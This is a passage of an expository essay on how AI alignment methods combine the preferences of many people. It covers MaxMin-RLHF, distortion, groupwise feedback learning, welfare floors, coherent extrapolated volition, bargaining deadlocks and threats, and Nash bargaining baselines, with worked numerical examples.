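$$\min_\pi \; \max_g \; L_g(\pi)$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws a comparison, raises the weight of the group that comparison came from according to the loss, and updates the model by an amount proportional to that weight. Groups with high accumulated losses therefore come to dominate training. The algorithm also corrects for group size, so a small group does not fall behind merely because its comparisons are drawn less often.

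The correction for size matters because balancing the data accounted for much of MaxMin-RLHF's apparent advantage. In a synthetic test, Ramesh and colleagues made two groups the same size but one harder to learn, so balancing could not help. Their method still reached a lower worst-group loss than DPO. They report no significant advantage when the groups are the same size and about equally hard to learn.

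They also trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary training, the robust method improved results for the worst-performing country and narrowed the differences between countries. But the "preferred" answer in each training pair was the country's most popular one, and the other was a random alternative, so Nigerians who disagreed with most other Nigerians had no influence on the result.

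A low training loss is also a poor substitute for a good outcome. Suppose group A's members split evenly between two answers, while 90% of group B's choices favour one of them. No model can predict A's choices better than a coin toss.

| Group | Loss of the untrained model | Lowest possible loss | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (split 50/50) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| B (split 90/10) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

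The largest loss can never fall below 0.69, and the untrained model already achieves that. By this standard, a model that has learned nothing about group B is as good as one that predicts B perfectly. Brodkey and colleagues object more generally that minimising the largest loss does not control how far each group's loss is from the lowest it could reach. The groups with the highest losses may be the hardest to predict, and the groups that training could help most may have lower losses.

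Ramesh and colleagues' own remedy for a different problem happens to help here. They worried that concentrating on the worst group might make average results much worse, so they proposed a mixture:

$$(1-\chi) \sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi) + \chi \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

The weights $\mu_g$ can be equal, and χ runs from 0, which minimises the average loss, to 1, which minimises only the largest. This objective guarantees every group some influence, like the mixture of average and lowest gain in the reservoir example. With two equally weighted groups and χ at 0.5, group B has at least a quarter of the total weight, and the best model predicts B's choices as well as possible. The paper leaves open how to choose χ. A more direct remedy is to subtract each group's lowest possible loss first, which makes B the group with the most to gain.

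### Distortion and hidden intensity

Subtracting a group's best result requires knowing that result, and comparisons may not be enough to determine it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much utility can be lost when it is unknown. It defines a training method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained model delivers, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had. This measure follows the sum rule, since it averages over everyone.

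They let users have different utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the gap between two answers' utilities multiplied by a number κ. The higher κ is, the more reliably users choose the answer they value more.

Suppose κ is 4 and there are a hundred possible answers. For 17% of users, answer A is worth 1 and every other answer is worth 0. For the remaining 83%, A is worth 0 and every other answer is worth 0.1. The first group chooses A over any other answer 98% of the time, and the second does so 40% of the time, so overall A wins 50% of its comparisons. The other answers also tie with each other, so data with one comparison per user can't be used to tell A from the rest. But A has an average utility of 0.17, and the others have 0.083. A method that has to guess will usually pick one of the others and deliver about half the utility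 that A would.

No training method can avoid such cases if each user supplies one comparison. The lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{e^{\kappa}+1}{e^{\kappa}-1}$$

This is about 1.08 when κ is 1, 2.07 when κ is 4, and 5 when κ is 10. The result gets worse as choices become more reliable, because a user who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is.

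Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats in head-to-head comparisons. Ordinary RLHF has a distortion of at least about κ even without a penalty for leaving the reference model, and its distortion can grow exponentially with κ when the model must stay close to the reference. But in a 2026 result that Brodkey and colleagues discuss, Kazusato Oko and others show that RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to κ if developers cap extreme rewards and draw both answers in each comparison independently from the reference model.

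The example with answer A also suggests a solution. If the developer can identify the enthusiastic 17% of users, it can see from their comparisons that they overwhelmingly prefer A.

### One policy for overlapping groups

Brodkey and colleagues use this information in a method called Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback. An assistant with user accounts often knows something about each user from their settings, instructions and earlier conversations. The method takes a list of groups that the developer has drawn up in advance and learns a policy that can give different lotteries over answers to members of different groups. It then holds the policy to a separate standard for each group *k*:

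$$\text{Distortion}_k = \frac{\text{average utility in group } k \text{ under its own best fixed lottery}}{\text{average utility in group } k \text{ under the policy}}$$

A fixed lottery gives every member the same chances. Both the policy and the benchmark must stay within a set distance of a reference lottery, so a group's benchmark is never a lottery the developer has ruled out.

The developer can't solve a separate problem for each group because people can belong to more than one. A 65-year-old coffee expert, for example, belongs to an older group that may prefer one answer and an expert group that may prefer another, but can receive only one lottery. Treating every combination of groups as its own group doesn't work well either, because twenty groups can produce about a million combinations, most with hardly any data.

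The method instead keeps a lottery and a weight for each of the original groups. When a user arrives, it mixes the lotteries of that user's groups according to their weights. It draws one answer from the mixture and another at random from the rest, and asks the user to choose between them. It uses that one choice to update the lotteries of all the user's groups, shifting each towards the winner and away from the loser. It also raises the weights of groups whose lotteries would have done better than the mixture and lowers the weights of the others. The final policy averages the mixtures from all the rounds.

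Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no fixed lottery beats the final policy by much in head-to-head comparisons within any group on the list. The possible margin shrinks as more of the group's members take part, and it grows only slowly with the number of groups. This result does not depend on utilities, so it avoids MaxMin-RLHF's problem with the missing zero. If users' choices also follow the Bradley-Terry model, each group's distortion falls to at most *D*(κ) as the data grow. That is the best possible guarantee when group membership gives no information about what people want.

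When membership is informative, they prove a stronger result. Suppose a group's best fixed lottery gives its members an average of 0.80, and they would average 0.82 if each received their personal favourite. The shortfall of 0.02 measures disagreement within the group, together with any cost of staying near the reference lottery. With enough data, the policy gives the group at least

$$0.80 - (D(\kappa) - 1)(0.02)$$

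When κ is 4, this is about 0.78. The general guarantee alone would allow utility to fall to 0.39. A developer therefore has a reason to define groups whose members agree, even if the groups overlap and disagree with each other.

The guarantees need a lot of data. With 3,000 comparisons, four answers, six groups and 95% confidence, the published formula limits the margin by which a rival lottery can beat the policy to about 1.2 in a group that contains half the users. The largest possible margin is 1, so this limit rules nothing out. The experiments are a better guide to how the method performs with a few thousand users.

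The first experiment used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The researchers treated the ratings as utilities and used them to simulate one comparison per person. They tested the policies on people whose ratings they had held back. The groups were all users together and subgroups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In the second experiment, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table gives the distortion for the group that did worst in each run, averaged over runs.

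| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm, with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained: every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On coffee, the worst-off group got roughly 93% of its best possible utility from the groupwise method and 78% from Nash learning. The second row shows that most of the improvement came from using the groups, since the algorithm was otherwise the same.

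On the coffee question, the untrained lottery did better for the worst-off than both methods that trained for the whole population. Those methods raised average utility across all coffee drinkers but left several groups worse off than a random cup would have. If the random cup counts as inaction, training for the average took the policy outside the acceptable set. The untrained lottery did badly on the sky question, partly because two of the six answers were false and hardly anyone wanted them.

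Both tests are small. Each involved one question with a handful of fixed options, and neither trained a language model. The researchers deliberately included some groups whose tastes differed from the average, and they chose the coffee groups by judgement after seeing some of the data. A method that uses groups will look better with these groups than with ones only weakly related to taste. The main tests also assumed that people always choose the coffee they rated higher. When the researchers added noise to the choices, the groupwise method still beat the other trained methods, but with very noisy choices one version of it did slightly worse on coffee than the random cup.

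Measuring each group against its own best outcome is also a different ideal from maximin. Suppose one group gets 0.8 and could have had 0.9, while another gets 0.3, which is the most that any answer could give it. The first has a distortion of 1.125, and the second has a distortion of 1, the best possible value, even though no available answer serves it well. A developer who tries to reduce the largest distortion will help the first group, while one who applies maximin to utility levels will help the second, if any change can.

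The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. A group that gets 0.4 out of a possible 0.8 has a distortion of 2. If we add 1 to all its utilities, the ratio becomes 1.8 to 1.4, or about 1.29, although nobody's preferences have changed. Brodkey and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, but that assumption does not determine what counts as 0.

### When separate answers are possible

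In Brodkey and colleagues' example, two types of user have opposite favourites. A shared answer gives an average utility of 1/2, and separate answers give 1. The distortion for the whole population is then 1/2, because the policy of giving separate answers does twice as well as the best fixed lottery. No compromise over a shared answer could achieve this, since the improvement comes from letting the AI choose a combination of answers instead of a single one.

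The additional options greatly reduce the deadlock that longer lists of stakeholders create. In the coin-flip model of the reservoir problem, the AI needed about a million options to expect one that helped all 20 people. If it can give each person a separate answer, it needs to try only two options per person on average, and adding a twenty-first person doesn't affect the first twenty.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that if the prompt names the group and nothing limits what the model can learn, the solution that is best for each group separately is also a maximin solution. The choice of rule therefore matters only because real models have limited capacity and data, so training for one group can interfere with what the model does for another.

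None of this helps when the AI's action produces one outcome for everybody. A reservoir releases the same water for every farm, a hospital can give a kidney to only one patient, and a committee has to publish a single statement. Wojtowicz and colleagues start from cases like these, where one decision affects several people who each have a preference about it.

Personal answers can also lead to a shared outcome. Suppose two people ask the same assistant for help buying the same flat. It can write each of them an excellent offer, but only one can move in. The conflict seems to disappear if we measure utility by how satisfied they are with their answers, but it remains if we measure utility by where they end up living. So before relying on personalisation, a developer has to check whether anyone's utility depends on what the AI tells other people or does for them.

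Separate answers also require the AI to know who is asking. Brodkey and colleagues assume that it knows each user's group memberships during training and afterwards. Some users will not want to reveal them, and if the AI puts a user in the wrong group, that user may get an answer meant for someone with opposite tastes.

### Minimum welfare floors

When people must share an outcome, a developer can still settle for less than maximin. A welfare floor guarantees a group a certain minimum, and above that minimum the AI is free to pursue something else. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study a model that serves a main population subject to a floor for a protected group:

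$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_2] \ge J_{\min}$$

Here $r_1$ is the main population's reward, $r_2$ is the protected group's, and $J_{\min}$ is the floor. The best policy is the one that ordinary RLHF would produce for the combined reward $r_1 + \lambda r_2$. If the protected group is already above the floor, $\lambda$ is 0 and the floor has no effect. Otherwise the algorithm raises $\lambda$ until the group reaches the floor.

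Suppose there are two answers, X and Y, which the reference model gives equally often. The main population's reward is 1 for X and 0 for Y, the protected group's is 0 for X and 1 for Y, and β is 0.5.

| Floor for the protected group | λ | Main population's reward | Protected group's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.69 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

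Maximin would give both groups 0.5, assuming that their rewards are comparable. A floor of 0.3 protects the named group less but leaves the main population better off. Floors are weaker than maximin in this sense, but they are attractive because a tiny further gain for the worst-off no longer justifies any loss to others. The last row shows that a floor for one named group can also be set too high. The main population has no floor of its own, so it becomes the worst-off group.

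Giving everybody the same floor avoids this. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that maximin is then the special case in which the designer sets the floor as high as possible, which is 0.5 in the example. The designer can also set it lower, so the choice between the sum rule and maximin becomes a choice of how high to set the floor.

Latham and Moharrami acknowledge that an absolute floor also has the missing-zero problem, because adding a constant to a group's utility may lift the group above the floor on paper, though no comparison can detect the constant. They point out that a floor on the group's gain over the reference model avoids the problem, because the constant cancels. The guarantee then depends on what the reference model gave the group, however little that was.

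Small groups also provide few comparisons, so the developer may wrongly believe that a group is above its floor. To guard against this, one of Latham and Moharrami's algorithms raises the floor by the possible error in the group's estimated reward. In the example, an error of up to 0.2 would raise the floor from 0.3 to 0.5, and the main population would be served less well because the group has little data. If no policy can reach the raised floor, the algorithm stops without returning a model. The guarantee covers only the group's average over all prompts, so the group may still get bad answers to particular questions.

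The paper's main experiment used about 74,000 comparisons, each labelled with the safer answer and the more helpful one. The algorithm maximised safety while keeping helpfulness above a floor, set at 70% of the possible improvement over the reference policy. It met the floor almost exactly in training and slightly exceeded it on new prompts, and the safety score also rose. The experiment shows that the algorithm can find the right λ, but gives no evidence on whether it protects people, because both scores came from the fitted reward models and neither represented a group.

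When there are several floors, a single policy has to satisfy them all. If both groups in the example had a floor of 0.6, no policy could satisfy both, because their rewards always add up to 1. Each additional floor can only shrink the set of acceptable policies. If each group's floor is the reward it gets from the reference model, leaving that model unchanged always satisfies every floor, but with enough opposed groups it may be the only option that does.

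## An AI for all of humanity, and the people who could block it

The training methods above serve a few groups of users at a time. Some researchers have also asked what a single AI should do if it became powerful enough to shape everyone's future. Such an AI would have about eight billion stakeholders. If it had to leave every one of them better off, two people with unusual preferences could stop it from doing anything.

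### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known answer comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a friend who wants to help will give him that one. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more like the person he wishes he were. The AI would do this for all of humanity and act where the results agree.

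Agreement here need not be unanimous. Yudkowsky writes that a strong preference among 10% of people might counter a weak and confused one among 60%. But he favours leaving things alone, so stopping the AI should take less agreement than making it act. In his later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI saves people from being wiped out, which nearly everyone would want, but leaves them to choose their own pizza toppings.

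For disagreements about things that matter more than pizza, the later description uses a method that the philosopher Nick Bostrom outlined in 2009 for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is, and the delegates bargain and vote. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a version with proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. In Bostrom's sketch, the delegates believe that voting works this way, but the option with the most votes actually wins. The belief stops a 51% majority from ignoring everyone else, because even a small minority seems to have a chance of winning, so it has something to trade.

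In the version for humanity, the delegates represent extrapolated people instead of theories. If *n* delegates fail to agree, each expects their favourite outcome to win with probability 1/*n*. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied this arrangement, called random dictatorship, as a way of making decisions, but here it is the baseline from which people bargain.

### Two people who rule out every improvement

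A designer could instead take the world without the AI as the baseline and allow only Pareto improvements on it. David Dalrymple (*A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, 2023) suggested a rule of this kind in reply to a critic. A randomly chosen person would pick the outcome, but only from the Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence.

This requirement is closely related to maximin over gains, which is slightly stricter because it ranks an outcome above the baseline only if everybody gains. The two rules can lead to different outcomes when there are many improvements, since a randomly chosen person may pick one that gives others almost nothing. But if there are no Pareto improvements, neither rule can improve on the baseline.

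The critic was Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what goals a powerful AI should have. He argues that among billions of people the set of Pareto improvements is almost certainly empty:

1. Gregg and Jeff each believe that heretics deserve punishment. Each counts any improvement in a heretic's life as a loss, and nothing the AI could offer would make up for it.
2. They follow different religions, and everyone in the world, including the two of them, is a heretic to at least one of them.
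3. Take any outcome that improves somebody's life. That person is a heretic to Gregg or to Jeff, so at least one of the two counts the outcome as a loss.
4. No outcome that improves anyone's life is therefore a Pareto improvement. Punishing heretics is not one either, because the heretics lose.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The number of options the AI considers makes no difference, as in the case of two farmers whose interests are exactly opposed.

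Deadlock can arise under even weaker conditions if people care who is in charge. Cederborg imagines Bob, who thinks a powerful AI has a duty to punish Dave and would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. Dave would rather have no AI than be punished by one. Every AI either punishes Dave or doesn't, so either Bob or Dave would object to it.

Bob would be worse off with even an idle AI than with no AI, so inaction is no longer the same as the baseline. One reader suggested making an idle AI the baseline instead. Cederborg replied with a second version of Bob, who doesn't mind an AI that never acts because he doesn't think it is in charge of anything. This Bob objects only once the AI does something without punishing Dave, which is enough to block every action again.

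All of this depends on there being people who would refuse every possible trade. The same reader pointed out that fanatics and heretics already trade with each other. For example, suppose a fanatic and nine heretics can share 20 pieces of cake. Each person gains one unit of utility for every piece they get, but the fanatic also loses one unit for every piece a heretic gets. If the fanatic takes 11 pieces and each heretic takes one, the fanatic gains 2 and each heretic gains 1, so everyone is better off.

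The example answers the claim that hostility always leads to deadlock, but the fanatic does very well out of it. Let *c* be the utility that the fanatic loses for each piece a heretic gets, and suppose each heretic gets *h* pieces. The fanatic gets 20 − 9*h* pieces and a gain of 20 − 9*h* − 9*ch*. Maximin over gains makes this equal to *h*, which gives

$$h = \frac{20}{10 + 9c}$$

| Hostility (*c*) | Cake for each heretic | Cake for the fanatic |
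|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 10.53 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 13.57 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 18.20 |

In every row all ten people gain the same amount of utility, so by maximin's standard the division is perfectly equal. The fanatic gets more cake only because he resents other people having any. As *c* grows, the heretics' share shrinks towards nothing and the fanatic comes to resemble Gregg.

### Bargaining from a random dictator

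Bargaining from a random dictatorship avoids the deadlock, because a fanatic who might lose the draw has a reason to make a deal. But Cederborg (2023) argues in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that such bargaining gives the most power to the people who most want to hurt others.

Suppose one delegate in a hundred represents a fanatic who wants an AI to punish everyone else as severely as it can. The fanatic would prefer a certain but lesser punishment for them to a small chance of the most severe one. In the table, 0 for the other 99 people means a world without the AI.

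| Outcome | Fanatic | Each other person |
|---|---|---|
| Good future | 0 | 1 |
| Lesser punishment | 0.5 | −5 |
| Maximum punishment | 1 | −1,000 |
| Random dictator (baseline) | 0.01 | −9.01 |

If the other 99 would all choose the good future, as the last row assumes, each of them has a 99% chance of a utility of 1 and a 1% chance of −1,000, for an average of −9.01. The lesser punishment is the only one of the three outcomes that everyone prefers to this baseline, so maximin over gains selects it, even though 99 of the 100 people would rather have no AI.

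The fanatic's power grows with the harm he wants to do. If the maximum punishment were −10,000, the others' baseline would be about −99, and they would accept far worse than −5 to escape it. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepts the objection and gives a similar calculation. If 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, that 1% can "steal the entire future". He calls this a more than sufficient reason not to use a random dictatorship as the baseline for bargaining.

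Cederborg has shown how bad a deal people might accept, but the deal they would actually reach depends on how they bargain. The delegates could agree on a lottery with a 96% chance of the good future and a 4% chance of the lesser punishment. This is worth 0.02 to the fanatic and 0.76 to each of the others, so everyone prefers it to the baseline. Maximin over gains selects the worse deal, in which the lesser punishment is certain, because that gives the fanatic a gain of 0.49 instead of 0.01.

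The threat also rests on a false belief. In Bostrom's parliament the option with the most votes wins, so without a deal the fanatic would lose. The other delegates make concessions to avoid a 1% danger that doesn't exist. Telling them the truth would remove the threat, but any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else, so Cederborg doesn't consider this a solution.

Dalrymple's restriction to Pareto improvements would rule out both punishments, since the victims would be worse off than without the AI. But it also gives Gregg and Jeff their veto back.

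### Reflection, exclusion and obedience

Perhaps nobody would still want heretics punished after enough reflection. In Yudkowsky's original essay, Fred decides to kill Steve and claims to be protecting other people. In fact he hates Steve, but he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he got over his hatred, he would be horrified by the murder, so Yudkowsky would not count it as part of Fred's volition. Many people who say that heretics belong in hell may be confused in a similar way.

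Cederborg answers that Bob's view is a value, not a mistaken belief, so learning more facts need not change it. Unanimity would also require reflection to change everyone who thinks like Bob. If there were 1,000 such people, each with an independent 99% chance of giving up the view, the chance that all of them would do so is about 1 in 23,000. The chances probably aren't independent, since the AI would extrapolate everyone's values by the same method, and a good argument might persuade them all. But reflection could also make some people's values worse. Wei Dai's list *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* includes the worry that human morality often comes from status games that exaggerate random parts of our values, with frightening results.

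Mild ill will is common. In survey figures cited in the debate, more than 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. But agreeing with a questionnaire is easy, and few of these people are likely to be as immovable as Gregg. Reflection would probably reduce their number further. Having fewer such people helps a great deal under a rule that weighs preferences, but hardly at all under one that gives each person a veto.

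Yudkowsky also considers leaving out some preferences in case most people turn out to be selfish even after reflection. In his plan, the AI first works out what everyone's extrapolated volition would produce. The extrapolated volitions of the people who contributed to the project then approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI starts again without those parts of people that, given unchecked power, would ignore everyone else's wishes and welfare. If they reject the new result too, the AI shuts down. Yudkowsky argues that people who would act unilaterally against others cannot fairly complain if others unilaterally leave them out.

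That seems a reasonable thing to say to Gregg. Dropping people from the list entirely is more dangerous, because the rule then stops protecting them. In Cederborg's example, an AI considers only two people. One is Bob, who regards half of humanity as heretics, and the other is an altruist who cares about the average quality of life. Both are satisfied if the AI makes life terrible for the heretics and wonderful for everyone else. The plan also gives the project's contributors a veto that nobody else has, and people who expect the AI to ignore them may fight over who builds it.

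A more practical reply is that developers will probably build AI systems that follow instructions, because this is easier and they would rather keep control. Dalrymple's own list is similarly modest. The AI would prevent catastrophes and perhaps carry out a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. Gregg would object to heretics getting clean water, but this approach doesn't promise him a veto.

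Cederborg and Chi argued in 2024 that this only postpones the problem. People who control an obedient AI may later use it to build one that acts on its own, and AI assistants may not give them enough time to choose that AI's goal well. Cederborg adds that a government or coalition that expects to lose power may launch its preferred design early. An assistant can work out what a rule for combining people's wishes would lead to, but it can't pick the right rule unless somebody has told it what would make a rule right. This is a good reason to study the question early, but it doesn't show that anyone must hand over control.

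### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg traces the problem to how the AI acquires preferences about a particular person, whom we can call Steve. Billions of other people have views about what should happen to Steve, and his own view is only one among them. Cederborg would therefore have the AI count a preference about Steve, or about anyone else, only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of counting it.

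The rule works well on the examples so far, without removing anyone from the list or requiring anyone to become a better person first. The AI would ignore the fanatic's wish to punish people, so the fanatic could not use it as a threat. Gregg and Jeff could no longer object to improvements in other people's lives. The ten people with the cake would get two pieces each.

It is hard to decide what a preference is about. Suppose Steve owns a factory that pollutes a river. His neighbours' wish that he stop is a preference about Steve, and he doesn't approve of it. If they wish for clean water instead, their preference doesn't mention him. Bob can restate his preference in the same way, by insisting that he cares about the AI's conduct and not about Dave. The AI needs a way to allow the neighbours' restatement and refuse Bob's, but the rule as worded doesn't provide one.

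"Concern for his well-being" can also be abused. Someone who believes that suffering saves souls may sincerely want Steve to suffer for his own good. The rule protects Steve only if the AI uses an account of well-being that he could accept. Cederborg admits that many cases are unclear, and he describes this kind of influence as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

He argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) that the same fault affects every AI that does what a group wants, including all versions of coherent extrapolated volition. He has also written that any such AI would be worse than extinction in expectation for an ordinary person, because that person has no reason to expect it to help rather than hurt them.

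This is an overstatement. Steve has little control over what strangers want for him, but he knows something about it, and most of them don't want to hurt him. The harm the exceptions can do depends on the rule. In the table with the fanatic, the sum rule chooses the good future (total 99) over the lesser punishment (total −494.5). The fanatic gets his way only if people bargain from a baseline that includes his threat.

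### Nash bargaining and Kosoy's baseline

It may be possible to count every preference and choose a better baseline. The usual tool is Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash. Let $d_i$ be the utility that person *i* gets if the bargaining fails. Among the outcomes that give everyone at least $d_i$, the rule picks the one with the largest product of gains:

$$\max_x \; \prod_i \big(U_i(x) - d_i\big)$$

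If one outcome gives two people gains of 2 and 8, and another gives them 3 and 4, the products are 16 and 12. Nash's rule picks the first outcome and maximin picks the second. Doubling one person's utilities doubles every product, so the choice stays the same, and adding a constant to them leaves the gains unchanged. Nash's rule therefore doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's.

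It also gives weight to the number of people affected, because each person contributes a factor to the product. In the example with the fanatic, it chooses the good future with a probability of about 96% and the lesser punishment otherwise. That is much better than maximin's choice, but the fanatic still gains something from his threat.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has looked for a baseline that concedes less. One candidate is what each person could secure if everyone else tried to hurt them as much as possible. Kosoy rejects this as a horrible place to start. Another is a world in which nobody exists. But if even one person prefers that world to any other, every change makes that person worse off, so the empty world counts as the best the AI can do.

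Kosoy's own proposal builds up the answer from smaller groups. For one person, the AI does whatever is best for that person. For a larger group *P*, it imagines removing each member in turn and works out the best outcome for those who remain. A person's baseline is the lowest utility they would get in any of these outcomes:

$$d_i(P) = \min_{j \in P} \; U_i\big(\text{best outcome for } P \text{ without } j\big)$$

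The AI then applies Nash bargaining from these baselines.

In Kosoy's example, *n* selfish people each get 1 if they exist and 0 if they don't. One hostile person wants nobody to exist and gets minus the number of people who do. A selfish person's baseline is 0, from the world without them. The hostile person's baseline is −*n*, because if the hostile person were gone, the others would all choose to exist. Suppose each selfish person exists with probability *p*. The hostile person then expects −*np*, which is a gain of *n* − *np*, and the product of all the gains is

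$$p^n (n - np) = n\,p^n(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives *np*^(*n*−1) = (*n* + 1)*p*^*n*, so

$$p = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With 99 selfish people, each exists with a probability of 99%. On average, less than one selfish person is missing, however large the group. The hostile person doesn't exist either, since nobody wants them to. The method works because the hostile person's baseline is the world that everyone else would choose without them. Any world slightly emptier than that is a gain for them, so they no longer have a veto.

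Kosoy describes the proposal as resistant to outliers, and for one outlier it is. With several, the result is much worse. Removing one of *k* hostile people leaves *k* − 1 others who have already made the world emptier, and that emptier world becomes the baseline for the next round of concessions. Repeating the calculation gives

$$p_k = p_{k-1} \cdot \frac{n}{n+k}, \qquad p_0 = 1$$

| Hostile people (with 1,000 selfish people) | Chance that each selfish person exists |
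|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 94.7% |
| 50 | 28.5% |
| 100 | 0.8% |

The danger also grows with population size. Ten hostile people among a thousand lower each selfish person's chance of existing by about 5 percentage points, but ten thousand among a million, the same proportion, leave practically nobody alive. Real people seldom want everyone else gone, and those who care about each other would insist on more than the selfish people in the example. Even so, a rule for all of humanity has to handle thousands of outliers at once.

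Readers also worried that the calculation treats removing people as acceptable. Kosoy replied that the AI considers such outcomes but chooses one only if enough people want it strongly enough. In the example, however, one person's wish is enough to give everyone else a small chance of not existing.

An alternative is to keep everybody in the world and have the AI ignore one person's preferences at a time. Kosoy notes that this may leave that person with something worse than death if others wish them harm. One reader preferred to start from what each person can secure against everyone else, since bargaining could then never leave anyone below that level. But that level is very low, because one person can't secure much against the whole of humanity.

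### Ignoring preferences about other people's lives

In the same discussion, Kosoy agreed that it might be better to discount "nosy" preferences, such as Alice's views about how Bob should live when Bob disagrees. Philosophers have long considered similar filters. Harsanyi thought that a utilitarian should ignore sadism, envy, resentment and malice. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* discusses a view on which a person's well-being depends on "laundered" preferences, those that remain after some kind of filter. On this view, the principle that every Pareto improvement is good applies only to laundered preferences.

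The proposals do not treat all preferences alike. Suppose Bob wants Dave punished, Dave's mother wants him to be healthy, and Intef wants an ancient temple rebuilt.

| Approach | Bob's wish | The mother's wish | Intef's wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all preferences about other people | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| Ignore hostile preferences | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| Cederborg's rule | Counts only if Dave approves | Counts | Counts |
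| Kosoy's baseline | Counts, but is not a veto | Counts | Counts, but is not a veto |

Ignoring every preference about other people is the simplest filter, but it discards kind preferences along with malicious ones. It would also discard people's concern for animals and future people, who may not be counted as stakeholders themselves. Ignoring only hostile preferences keeps the kind ones, but the AI then has to judge people's motives.

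Any filter of this kind has another drawback, which Amartya Sen identified in 1970. In his example, two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of a scandalous novel. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

If the AI considers only what each person wants to read, Prude doesn't read the book and Lewd does, yet both would prefer that Prude read it instead. An AI that ignores nosy preferences can pass over an outcome that everyone likes better. Cederborg's rule might avoid this, because Prude and Lewd could each approve of counting the other's wish as part of a deal.

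Intef's wish is harder to deal with because it isn't about a person. In Cederborg's example, builders in ancient Egypt took apart a Middle Kingdom temple and used the stones for a New Kingdom one, which later fell too. Intef thinks any AI that can restore the older temple must do so, while Ahmose thinks it must use the same stones to restore the newer one. Each would rather have no AI than one that chooses wrongly. Neither wishes anyone harm, so every filter in the table keeps both wishes, and a rule that requires everyone to gain then permits no action by the AI.

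An AI that measured gains by how people's own lives go could still rebuild one of the temples, or neither. By that standard, Intef loses very little when the AI uses the stones for Ahmose's temple, however strongly he objects. The designer would then have to decide what makes a life go well, much as Rawls did when he compared people's shares of primary goods instead of their satisfaction.

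## Who is put on the list

A designer has to decide which people to list, and whether to list anything besides people, before deciding which of a person's wishes should count. This decision matters under any rule, but most under maximin. Suppose a thousand people would each get a utility of 10 from action X and 6 from action Y. Adding one person who would get 2 from X and 5 from Y changes maximin's choice from X to Y.

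| | Before (X, Y) | After (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10,000 and 6,000 | 10,002 and 6,005 |
| Votes | 1,000 and 0 | 1,000 and 1 |
| Lowest utility | 10 and 6 | 2 and 5 |

Only maximin switches from X to Y. A thousand people then lose 4 each so that the newcomer can gain 3.

*Population-adjusted egalitarianism* (Zuber 2018) shows that this disregard for numbers can follow even from a principle that takes numbers into account, namely that one well-off person should make a small sacrifice if enough worse-off people each gain something, however little. Suppose a society of one rich and one poor person is copied a thousand times. One rich copy makes the sacrifice to give every poor copy a tiny gain, and then each of the other rich copies does the same. By the end, each rich copy has made one sacrifice and each poor copy has received a thousand tiny gains, which can still add up to very little.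 If copying a society can't change which option is better, the original rich person should make the sacrifice to give the original poor person that same small total. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) reaches leximin in a similar way, by combining indifference to copying with a principle against adding up many people's gains.

Under maximin, a designer who doubts that someone belongs on the list cannot reduce that person's influence by giving them less weight. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies whose preferences to collect when feedback is limited, using a formula that ranges from a weighted average to something close to maximin. Suitable weights in the average can meet the needs of subgroups that an unweighted average neglects, but the weighted and unweighted versions choose the same allocation when the formula is close enough to maximin.

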